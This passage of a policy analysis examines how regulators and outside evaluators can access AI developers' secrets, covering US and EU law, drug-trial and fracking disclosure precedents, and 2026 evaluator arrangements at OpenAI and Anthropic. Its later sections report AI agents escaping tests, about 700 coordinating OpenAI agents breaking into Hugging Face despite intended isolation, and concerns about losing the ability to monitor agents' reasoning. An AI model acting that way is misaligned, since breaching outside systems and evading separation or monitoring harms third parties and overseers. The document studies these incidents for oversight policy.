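Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would also require audits of frontier developers, and the House of Representatives has a bill on regulating these companies, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). A federal audit requirement would address the objection that OpenAI and CalChamber raised in 2024, and it would apply to American competitors in every state. Developers that still opposed it would need another reason, which the amendments they requested would help reveal. A company worried about theft would want limits on what auditors could copy or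 take away, while one worried about lawsuits would try to keep the audit report out of court even if it contained no secrets.

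## Whether the law already protects secrets given to regulators

Regulators have held valuable company secrets for decades, including the test data behind pesticides and the loan books of the largest banks. If the law keeps those secrets safe, officials could examine AI models without waiting for better cryptography. This argument largely holds for officials who obey the law, but it is much weaker when the threat is hackers. The law also treats private auditors differently from government employees.

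### What US agencies may release

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone, including a company's competitors, can ask a federal agency for its records about that company. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from a person or company. For decades, if a company had been required to hand over information, most courts protected it mainly when its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm.

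The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps. The Court ruled that the department could withhold the figures because the shops kept them private and the government had promised to do the same. It did not decide whether information would be protected without such a promise, so a careful developer would get one in writing.

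This test depends on how a company treats its information, not on why it wants secrecy. An embarrassing safety result, like a training method, can qualify if it counts as commercial and the company has kept it private, so the exemption also gives developers some protection from bad publicity.

But Exemption 4 doesn't cover information that the government produces itself. In 2010 a federal appeals court ordered the Federal Reserve to release records of its emergency loans partly for this reason. If government testers found that a model could help design a pathogen, their finding might fall outside the exemption unless it revealed something the developer had supplied. The government would then need other grounds for withholding it, such as national security.

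The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The company can't sue under the act, but it can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its information. Agencies normally have to warn the company before a planned release, which gives it time to go to court, but it gets no warning of a leak.

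### Publishing a secret and showing it to an official

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay for private property that it takes. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court decided that a trade secret can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, and a 1978 law allowed the agency to publish health and safety data. Whether publication would be a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data:

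- **Before 1972:** No taking. The government had made no specific promise of secrecy, and the Court held that the Trade Secrets Act alone did not amount to one.
- **From 1972 to 1978:** Possibly a taking, because the pesticide law in force had promised to protect trade secrets.
- **After the 1978 law:** No taking. Monsanto knew the new terms and submitted data anyway in order to register its products.

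Hattingh describes the Court as striking down part of the law, but it left the law in place and told Monsanto to seek compensation.

Philip Morris won more in 2002, when a federal appeals court in Philip Morris v. Reilly blocked Massachusetts's plan to publish the ingredients of tobacco products where doing so could reduce risks to public health. Hattingh explains that nobody had explicitly promised the company secrecy, but the court inferred a reasonable expectation of it from the American tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients to themselves.

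Both disputes were mainly about making secrets public. An official who reads a training recipe in confidence doesn't destroy its value, so these cases give a developer little basis for refusing to show it to her. The cases matter more if a legislature wants to make the recipe public.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

xAI is using the takings argument against California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that it has no exception for trade secrets and covers models released since January 2022.

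xAI sued on 29 December 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit*. xAI also argues that the law is too vague and violates its right to free speech. As an example of the harm it fears, xAI says that if OpenAI discovered xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI "would almost certainly acquire that dataset", according to a press report reposted by SoylentNews.

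That is a plausible fear, but a summary need not reveal much. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares it to an ingredient label. Hattingh notes that a developer could say it filters its data without explaining how. He knows of no case in which a court treated the disclosure of a trade secret as an outright seizure of property, which is xAI's more ambitious claim. xAI also claims that the law damages its property too much. To decide this, a court would weigh the economic harm, the law's purpose and what xAI could reasonably have expected. Hattingh thinks California's case is weaker for older models, because a company can't now choose not to release them.

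In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims "generalized". The company had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors' in ways that deserved protection. The judge didn't decide whether the law was constitutional.

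OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their training-data summaries, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance would be ruinous. But xAI's secrets may differ from theirs, and a company can comply by saying very little. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many developers have given only vague summaries, or none, under a similar EU rule.

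xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

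Copyright owners could also use the summaries to decide whom to sue. The Center for Investigative Reporting, which filed a brief against xAI, is already suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using its journalism without permission. xAI may therefore have objected to avoid lawsuits as well as to keep information from competitors.

### Redactions that the developer makes itself

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act avoid xAI's objection by letting developers leave trade secrets out of the safety documents they publish. Under SB 53, a developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But the developer initially decides what counts as a secret.

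A developer that fears bad publicity could exploit the broad legal definition of a trade secret. Hattingh notes that it often takes a court case to settle whether something qualifies. Until then, the developer can black out an awkward passage by arguing that a rival would want it.

Hattingh compared four state bills in 2025. In all but California's, the attorney general could ask for the full text but had no procedure for contesting a redaction. Hattingh proposes that developers send their redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them. He would also require developers to publish trade secrets that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk. They could still withhold details whose release would endanger security, and the law could exempt model weights entirely.

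His concern about waiting comes from the Philip Morris case. If developers can rely on these redaction rights for years, they may persuade a court that they reasonably expected to keep them, and a later disclosure law could then be a taking. Confidential checks by the attorney general would carry much less of this risk because they don't make the secrets public.

### How bank examiners see almost everything

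Bank supervision gives officials deep access to confidential information, little of which becomes public. US examiners can inspect almost any of a bank's records, and teams of them work permanently on the largest banks. A bank normally can't publish its own supervisory rating. Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act covers examination reports, including examiners' own conclusions, which Exemption 4 doesn't cover.

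Federal law also lets a bank show examiners confidential advice from its lawyers without losing the right to withhold that advice from someone who sues it. If Congress gave an AI regulator similar powers and protections, which would require no cryptography, developers would have much less reason to fear that cooperating would produce evidence for people suing them.

The drawback of confidential bank supervision is that outsiders can't easily tell whether supervisors are doing their job. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, which its customers didn't know about until the Federal Reserve disclosed them the following month. An AI regulator with the same confidentiality rules could learn that a model was dangerous and fail to act, and the public wouldn't find out until after an accident.

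### The European Commission's power to demand access

The European Union's AI Act provides for both access and confidentiality. *Article 91*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires developers of general-purpose models to supply the documents and information the Commission needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks that affect the whole EU.

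Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for source code, model weights and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also order the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so the rules address the evaluators' need for secrecy as well as the developer's.

Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and request only data they strictly need. Experts the Commission appoints must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must first assess their security arrangements. The developer can object that an expert isn't independent or qualified, but the regulation doesn't let the developer choose a different one. This is a large change from the voluntary evaluations in which developers choose the testers.

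Gauci argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that Article 78 favours companies, because regulators have to show that they need information, while a company can cause delay merely by claiming that it is secret. The 2026 regulation partly addresses this problem. In formal proceedings, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify its claim for each document, and can treat unsupported claims as invalid. But the regulation covers only the Commission's work on general-purpose models, so Gauci's criticism may still apply to national authorities that oversee other AI systems.

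He also cites a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company that had refused to explain an automated decision. The Court held that when a company claims its method is a trade secret, an authority or court, not the company, must weigh the competing interests. The state redaction rules give American developers more freedom.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked some leading developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, and how much access they give outside evaluators. More than 30 companies received requests about copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory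 Powers*.

Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but the Commission titled them "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that a company that doesn't answer risks a fine only after it ignores a second request. The developers answered, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many times their AI agents had escaped from tests and which incidents had occurred in Europe.

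Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that officials had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents have been doing. Confidentiality rules can't help with that, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

These requests are only a weak test of whether developers are satisfied with the law's protection, because describing security practices is much less risky than handing over model weights. A developer's response to a demand for employee-level access would be better evidence.

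### One request under both systems

Suppose a regulator wants a model's training recipe and the results of tests on whether the model can help make biological weapons. How far the law protects the developer's secrets depends on which regulator is asking.

| | US federal agency | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Can it insist? | No general AI law lets it, though an agency investigating a suspected offence may have subpoena powers | Yes, if it needs the material to check compliance |
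| Who else may see it? | Other agencies in some cases; Congress, against which the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions don't apply | Appointed experts; other authorities where the law allows; sometimes another company's outside advisers |
| Can the public obtain it? | Almost certainly not the recipe; probably not the developer's own results; less clear for tests that the agency ran | Normally not, unless there is an overriding public interest |
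| What happens after a leak? | The official risks a year in prison and dismissal | The official risks disciplinary action, and the developer can seek damages from the EU |

If the Commission uses one developer's documents to build a case against a second, a few named outside lawyers and technical experts may read the documents in full, because the second developer has a right to defend itself. These advisers can't be the second developer's employees and mustn't share the contents with it. They must inform the Commission if they go to work for it within three years of the investigation. The Commission can also withhold a document in exceptional cases. But the advisers, like evaluators who serve several developers, could still carry what they learned to their next client.

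Punishing an official who leaked the recipe would not undo the leak, any more than suing an evaluator would. Damages might compensate the developer if it could prove who leaked the recipe and how much it lost as a result, but proving this would be difficult if the recipe had gone to a competitor in a country that refused to cooperate.

### Where legal protection runs out

Prison terms for officials who disclose secrets don't stop outsiders from hacking a regulator. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, told Congress that intruders had read emails containing highly sensitive information about banks. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had spied on about 100 officials for more than a year, and that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then shared less with the agency electronically. Both banks were used to close supervision, so their security concerns were probably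 not just an excuse to avoid it.

Each additional copy of a model's weights gives hackers another target. Suppose a developer, a regulator, its contractor and a second agency each hold a copy, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a year. The chance of at least one breach that year is almost 4%, compared with 1% if only the developer holds the weights. Officials can avoid creating the other three copies by examining the weights on the developer's computers.

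The Trade Secrets Act generally doesn't apply to private auditors hired by the developer. They are bound by their contracts and by ordinary trade-secret law, under which deliberate theft can lead to ten years in prison. An auditor may therefore face a harsher penalty than an official for stealing a secret, but no general statute requires auditors to protect secrets as well as a government agency would. Lawmakers could fix that by setting security standards for auditors.

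Secrets are harder to protect once foreign governments have them. A developer that sells its model in ten countries might receive ten requests for its training recipe, and US secrecy law wouldn't bind the foreign officials who read it. The AI Act lets the EU share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it, but a hostile intelligence service won't honour such an agreement. With secure computation, the developer could prove an agreed fact to all ten governments without giving any of them the recipe.

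The law therefore gives developers good protection against an honest regulator publishing their secrets or passing them to a competitor. Rules like those for banks could also reduce developers' fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Developers who fear theft need technical protection, but letting officials work on the developer's own machines may be enough.

Cryptographic tools are more useful when the regulator has secrets too. The Commission can order a developer to stop logging the Commission's test questions, but officials using the developer's machines can't easily check whether it has obeyed. Attestation could give them evidence that the software handling their questions doesn't keep a copy.

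## Trade-secret claims over drug trials and fracking chemicals

Outsiders can rarely check whether an AI developer has good grounds for secrecy, but they were eventually able to check similar claims in two other industries. Drug companies fought the release of full reports on their clinical trials, and energy companies withheld the names of chemicals they pumped underground for fracking. When a regulator checked the drug companies' claims one by one, it rejected most of them. Economists who studied fracking, however, found that some of the energy companies' secrets were worth copying.

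### What the full Tamiflu reports changed

Governments bought large stocks of Tamiflu, a flu drug made by the Swiss company Roche, in case of a pandemic. The UK alone spent £424 million. A main argument for buying it was that it prevented complications such as pneumonia. In 2006 the Cochrane Collaboration, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, accepted this claim based on a paper that pooled ten Roche trials. Three years later Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that only two of the ten had appeared in full in a journal.

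Cochrane's reviewers asked Roche for the missing data. Roche wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement first, and they refused. Roche later told them that another group was already working on a similar analysis, a reason that had nothing to do with protecting the drug from competitors. The reviewers wanted the clinical study reports, which describe in detail how a trial worked and what happened to the patients, and can run to thousands of pages. They got parts of some reports from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new drugs for the EU, and in 2013 Roche agreed to release the full set.

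In 2014 the reviewers published their results from 20 trials. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from seven days to 6.3, but the reviewers found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital or prevented serious complications. Patients who took it reported pneumonia less often, but the full reports showed that none of the trials had defined pneumonia, and the benefit was not statistically significant in the five that recorded it on a detailed form.

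Roche disputed the conclusions. Dobson and colleagues, whose work Roche helped fund, reanalysed the trials in 2015 and found fewer hospital admissions among patients with confirmed flu. In 2023, Hanula and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found no such benefit. So the release left open how well the drug works, but it exposed a weakness that readers of the journal articles could not have seen.

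Competitors would have gained little from the reports. Patents covered the drug, and US regulators did not approve a generic version until August 2016, more than three years after Roche agreed to release everything. Whatever Roche's motives, withholding the reports did more to protect Tamiflu's reputation than to keep its formula from competitors.

### How AbbVie's claim shrank

AbbVie sells Humira, an anti-inflammatory drug that was reportedly the world's best-selling medicine in 2014. In January 2013 the EMA decided to release three Humira trial reports under the EU's rules on public access to documents, and AbbVie sued to stop it. A rival drugmaker, UCB, was among those asking for Humira data, according to The Pharma Letter's *Court stops EMA from disclosing clinical trial documents from AbbVie and InterMune*. So AbbVie had some reason to worry about competitors.

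The European Ombudsman's *Decision on own-initiative inquiry OI/3/2014/FOR* describes what happened next. AbbVie at first insisted that the reports were entirely confidential, and in April 2013 a judge temporarily blocked their release. In November a higher court overturned that order because AbbVie had not shown that releasing any specific piece of information was likely to cause it serious and irreparable damage. AbbVie then proposed blacking out certain passages. The EMA accepted some of its proposals, and AbbVie dropped the case in 2014. Each time someone else asked for the same reports, the EMA reconsidered the redactions, and it eventually released most of what it had hidden.

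The EMA called the agreed redactions "very limited", according to The Pharma Letter's *EMA confirms AbbVie's withdrawal of court cases*. But the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, considered them significant and sent the agency 75 questions about them. By 2016 few commercial redactions remained, but she was not convinced by those either. For example, the EMA had withheld batch numbers because they might reveal where and when AbbVie made the drug, although companies print these numbers on every box they sell.

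It had also withheld, as commercially confidential, two tables showing how different groups of patients responded to Humira, on the grounds that AbbVie was working on new doses. But all the patients in the tables had received the same dose. The published text stated that one of the tables showed no clinically important differences between groups. O'Reilly thought the withheld figures suggested otherwise for at least some groups, which a doctor would want to know.

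InterMune brought a similar case over Esbriet, a lung drug and the only product it sold. Pharmafile's *InterMune drops EMA lawsuit over data release* (2014) quotes the company's warning of "serious and irreparable economic harm", partly because releasing the data might weaken its intellectual property. Arnold & Porter's *Interim Relief Granted in Challenge to EMA's Decision* (2013) reports that a competitor had requested the documents, although The Pharma Letter described the requesters as academic researchers.

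InterMune also won a temporary order and lost it on appeal. It could then argue for a new one, but it withdrew the request in June 2014. Murray (2014), in *A surprising development in the case of InterMune vs the EMA*, found this strange because the company still wanted the court to prohibit the release but no longer sought protection until the court decided. The General Court (2014) still treated the main case as pending that July. InterMune may have concluded that it could not prove specific harm, even if its fears were sincere.

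### What a company has to prove

In January 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that a company objecting to disclosure must explain concretely how releasing particular information would harm it. PTC Therapeutics had argued that the EMA should presume that a whole trial report, requested by a competitor, was confidential. MSD Animal Health had made the same argument about toxicology reports. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), the agency does not have to presume this and may examine each document individually. PTC lost because it had not told the EMA which passages could damage its business, or why.

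The court's adviser had recommended the opposite ruling, as Bore (2020) points out in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*. PTC lost, but it delayed the release for more than four years. In November 2015 the EMA had decided to disclose the report, but temporary court orders, upheld on appeal according to Taylor Wessing, kept it private while the case continued. A delay of that length would make most findings about an AI model useless, since developers replace their models much faster than drug companies replace their drugs.

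### How many secrecy claims survived a check

In October 2016 the EMA began publishing trial reports without waiting for requests. Under this scheme, Policy 0070, a company proposes passages to black out on commercial grounds and justifies each one. The EMA, which already has the full text, then decides which to allow.

The European Medicines Agency's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the first year. Companies proposed 454 commercial redactions, with repeats within a document counted once. The agency rejected 345 of them (76%). It found that 216 of those lacked sufficient justification and 172 covered information that was already public, with some rejected for more than one reason. It allowed commercial redactions on only 134 of about 1.3 million pages.

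These figures don't show that companies were trying to hide bad news. Half of the rejected claims concerned information that was already public, which redaction could not have hidden. The EMA inferred that companies did not routinely check what was public. Lawyers told to protect a company's secrets also have good reason to claim too much, since missing a secret may harm the company far more than making an excessive claim. A badly justified claim may still concern a real secret.

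The 109 accepted redactions mostly covered information that a competitor could use. Two-thirds concerned the drug's composition, its manufacture or the laboratory methods used to study it. Another 18 covered plans for future development. The reports therefore did contain secrets, but companies could remove them without withholding the trial results.

The small number of redacted pages probably understates how much companies keep secret. A senior official at the drug company Janssen advised others to leave confidential information out of the reports in the first place, according to Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy*. Leaving it out is harmless if the information is irrelevant to safety, but otherwise could make a report less useful to the regulator as well as the public.

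Companies also removed a lot of information to protect patients' privacy. In half of the 54 applications published that year, they blacked out all individual case histories, and in 11 they removed every mention of patients' side effects. These redactions may have been necessary, but they probably hindered researchers more than the commercial ones did. An AI developer could similarly cite its users' privacy to withhold records of harmful conversations, even if it had no trade secret to protect.

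Companies later claimed confidentiality less often. Quigley reports in *Transparency on Clinical Data* that they proposed commercial redactions in seven of 46 Covid-related applications published in 2022, or 15%, compared with 52% of applications in the first year of Policy 0070. The EMA accepted redactions in three of the seven. Companies may have learned which claims would fail, but the pandemic may also have made them more reluctant to look secretive.

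A 2017 EMA survey of 131 users of its website supports the companies. It found that 62% worked in or for the drug industry. Some said they used the reports to follow competitors. The respondents were volunteers and may not have been typical users, but even the redacted reports apparently had some commercial value.

### Fracking chemicals and the FracFocus registry

In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, a company pumps water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to release oil or gas. People who live nearby want to know which chemicals might get into their water. Since 2010, 28 US states have required companies to report the chemicals they use to FracFocus, a public database run by two associations of state officials, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *The Role of Chemicals Reporting in Controlling Hydraulic Fracturing Risks*. But a company can withhold a chemical's identity by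 declaring it a trade secret.

Unlike the EMA, FracFocus doesn't decide whether trade-secret claims are valid. *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws* (2013), a critique from Harvard Law School, points out that the organisations behind FracFocus are not subject to public-records laws. A landowner therefore can't demand that FracFocus provide the information a company left out. If the company didn't also report to the state, she can't challenge its trade-secret claim there either. Dundon, Abkowitz and Camp surveyed state regulators and disputed some of the critique's conclusions about how well FracFocus worked.

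Kate Konschnik and Archana Dayalu of Harvard measured how often companies used the exemption. In their 2016 paper, they found a withholding rate of 16.5% on forms filed between 2013 and April 2015, according to Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking*. The US Environmental Protection Agency had found a rate of 11% for 2011 to 2013. Konschnik had expected companies to withhold less as they became comfortable with the registry. The increase suggests some claims were excessive, but the two studies may have counted differently, and companies may have started using newer chemicals.

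Neglect may also have played a part. In Harvard Law School's *Disclosures on fracking lacking, study finds*, Konschnik said companies would not take the time to report fully if they thought regulators didn't take the matter seriously.

### A list that hides the recipe

Konschnik and Dayalu also compared two ways of filling in the form. A company could list each product it used, such as a friction-reducing fluid, with its chemicals, but this might reveal the supplier's formula to competitors. Or it could list all the chemicals together without linking them to products, which is called the systems approach. Residents would still learn what had gone into the ground, but competitors would have much more trouble working out the formula. If a company listed 20 chemicals from five products, and each chemical could belong to any one of the products, there would be about 95 trillion possible combinations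 (5^20). A good chemist could rule out most of these but might not find the right one.

Withholding rates were more than 75% lower when companies used the combined list. A 75% reduction from 16.5% would leave a rate of about 4%. This is some of the best evidence that secrecy can be a real obstacle to disclosure, since companies apparently revealed much more once they could protect their suppliers' recipes. The combined list is also a simple example of structured transparency that needs no cryptography.

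But companies chose which format to use, and those that picked the combined list may have been more willing to disclose anyway. If so, the format deserves less credit. A better test came in 2016, when the combined list became widely recommended as a way to reduce withholding, according to Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi's *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18*. Underhill (2024), who analysed the registry up to the end of 2022, still describes trade-secret claims as a major gap in the data.

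Withholding a chemical even from the combined list needs a different explanation. The company might be using a new ingredient whose name alone would help a rival, or a supplier might have refused to tell it what a product contained. The company might also fear how the neighbours would react to the name.

### Whether competitors copied what they saw

Fracking companies had warned that disclosure would give away valuable secrets. Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2021), in *Learning by Viewing*, tested this with data on Pennsylvania shale gas wells. They had complete records of the chemicals companies used before disclosure began, and they knew when competitors could see each well's information. This let them check whether companies changed their fluids once they could see what others had used.

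Fetter and colleagues found that companies chose more similar chemicals after disclosure, in a way that suggests imitation. Companies that chose carefully whom to copy drilled more productive wells. The most productive companies, whose ideas others copied most often, innovated less. So the secrets were valuable, and publishing them had a long-term drawback as well as a benefit.

This also shows that the combined list may expose a drilling company's secrets even while it protects a supplier's. The list hides how the supplier makes each product, but competitors can still see which chemicals the drilling company chose to use together, and that was the kind of information they copied.

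The study measured the effects of publication, so it is only weak evidence against showing AI training methods to an auditor in confidence.

### What publicity achieved

Disclosure also seems to have made fracking cleaner. In *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025) studied water quality before and after states introduced their disclosure rules, using salts typical of fracking as a sign of pollution. They report that the rules reduced fracking's effect on surface water by 9–14%. Companies spilled less wastewater, and most of the improvement came from cleaner operations, since the amount of fracking did not fall significantly.

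The improvement was greatest in places with strong local media and active protest movements, which suggests that public pressure caused much of it. The rules had trade-secret exemptions throughout, so the improvement did not depend on companies disclosing every chemical.

These results give companies another reason to resist disclosure. A company would probably rather keep its reports private if letting neighbours read them forces it to spend money preventing spills. The results also count against relying only on confidential audits. If an AI auditor reports privately to a regulator, journalists and campaigners can't use the findings to put pressure on the developer, so the regulator alone has to make it improve.

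### What carries over to AI

The drug cases are most relevant to AI test results, and the fracking studies to training methods. Neither industry had anything quite like model weights.

| Information | What a competitor could do with it | What protects the owner after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trial report | Plan its own trials better | Patents; EU limits on using another company's trial data |
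| Fracking recipe | Use it at the next well | Little, unless the company has a patent |
| AI test results and incident reports | Very little, unless they explain how to cause harm or build the model | Often needs no protection from competitors |
| AI training methods | Use them in the next training run | Little, unless the company has a patent |
| Model weights | Run the model immediately | Laws that a foreign thief can ignore |

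A drug patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, and anyone can read it. A competitor that knows how to make the drug still can't legally sell it where the patent applies, and would also need a factory and a regulator's approval. Someone with a copy of a model's weights needs only enough computers to run the model. A developer can therefore reasonably object to publishing weights, even though drug companies survived the publication of their trial reports.

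Policy 0070 suggests a way to handle the rest. A regulator could ask a developer to justify each redaction separately, and reject those that cover public information or for which the developer names no specific harm. The single reason Anthropic gave for 27 answers on the 2025 transparency index would probably fail such a test, even if some of the 27 were real secrets. But the EMA could check the claims because drug companies had to give it the full reports before they could sell their drugs. An official who receives only the redacted version of an AI safety report can't check the developer's claims.

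The regulator can also make mistakes. In 2017 the EMA published a document from which readers could recover the blacked-out text, because the company had not locked the redactions. A member of the public noticed the next day. The agency removed the document within 48 hours of publication and judged the risk to patients negligible. The same mistake with model weights would be much more serious, because a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download three terabytes in less than seven hours.

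## What happened when outside evaluators worked inside AI companies

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders examine some of their most closely guarded material. The companies relied on contracts and supervised work on their premises rather than waiting for better cryptography. The companies and the evaluators then argued about which questions the evaluators could ask, which employees they could talk to and what they could publish. These disputes are better evidence of the companies' motives than the companies' letters about bills, because the companies had to spell out each restriction.

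### What OpenAI's testers agreed to in 2025

In November 2025 OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers could use their results in non-commercial research, but they needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything. OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and check facts. It offered to pay all the testers, whatever they found, and some declined the payment.

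The contracts defined confidential information much more broadly than trade secrets, to include OpenAI's finances, the terms of the contract and everything a tester discovered by using an unreleased OpenAI model. If a tester found that the model lied to its users, the finding was confidential even if it revealed nothing about how OpenAI had built the model.

One extract from OpenAI's contract with testers ended the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI's lawyers evidently recognised from this distinction that the contract also protected other kinds of information. The same extract let testers disclose information under a court order, so these terms protected OpenAI better from bad publicity than from lawsuits.

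OpenAI still had this power of approval in June 2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR had seen the model's unedited reasoning, so OpenAI had good grounds to check the post for secrets, but engineers and lawyers could have done that. The communications staff may have been coordinating the post with the launch, or they may have cared about how the findings would look.

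### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of records and invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

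By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had given the investigators valuable access, but very little time to use it. To read every transcript during the six days, each investigator would have had to finish about 72 extremely long transcripts a day. The investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

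The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues suggest for an entire limited-assurance audit.

The agreed scope excluded the origins of the agents' behaviour in training, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to prevent another breach. An auditor would want to examine the investigation and the plans to judge how well the company responded, and a rival could learn little from them about building a model. But OpenAI had an innocent reason to leave them out, because its investigation was still under way.

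OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. When it did, it usually cited intellectual property. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures about the transcripts and part of one agent's name. The report states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

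The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents affected their judgment while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their main claims, but readers can't know what the report would have said without that worry.

This pressure existed because OpenAI did not have to invite anyone, so better protection for trade secrets would not have removed it. A law requiring developers to admit investigators after a serious incident would have reduced the pressure.

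### Pledges and negotiations

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish their key findings without the company editing them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise about access on 12 September. Within days OpenAI also endorsed editorial independence for evaluators, but said companies should be able to protect sensitive information.

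Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) added to the organisation's earlier case for assessing training runs. Many risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which an outsider can't learn by asking a model questions.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible. The letter called for control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, it also said an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

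At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord listed independent evaluation among four safety measures, but Reuters reported that it did not say how to carry out the evaluations. A company could therefore claim to have kept its promise with almost any kind of evaluation. When OpenAI signed agreements with evaluators in November, it said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord, ITPro reported.

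Meanwhile Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with evaluators over publication. According to Reuters' sources, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, but three days later Anthropic seemed to have changed its position with some evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. It kept the right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could tell readers if it had made major redactions.

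One proposal was to stop evaluators from working at two AI companies at the same time, which addresses the fear that they might take secrets to a rival. Anthropic's right to approve reports is harder to explain as a way to protect secrets. A company worried only about secrets could ask a new firm to remove them and leave the rest of the report alone. Anthropic may have expected new firms to make mistakes, but it could correct those by commenting on a draft, without the power to block it.

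Tom's Guide describes a more balanced arrangement for METR's assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, which let it protect its secrets, but METR had to approve the final text.

### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. The Indian Express (2026) published both sides' accounts. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents were thinking.

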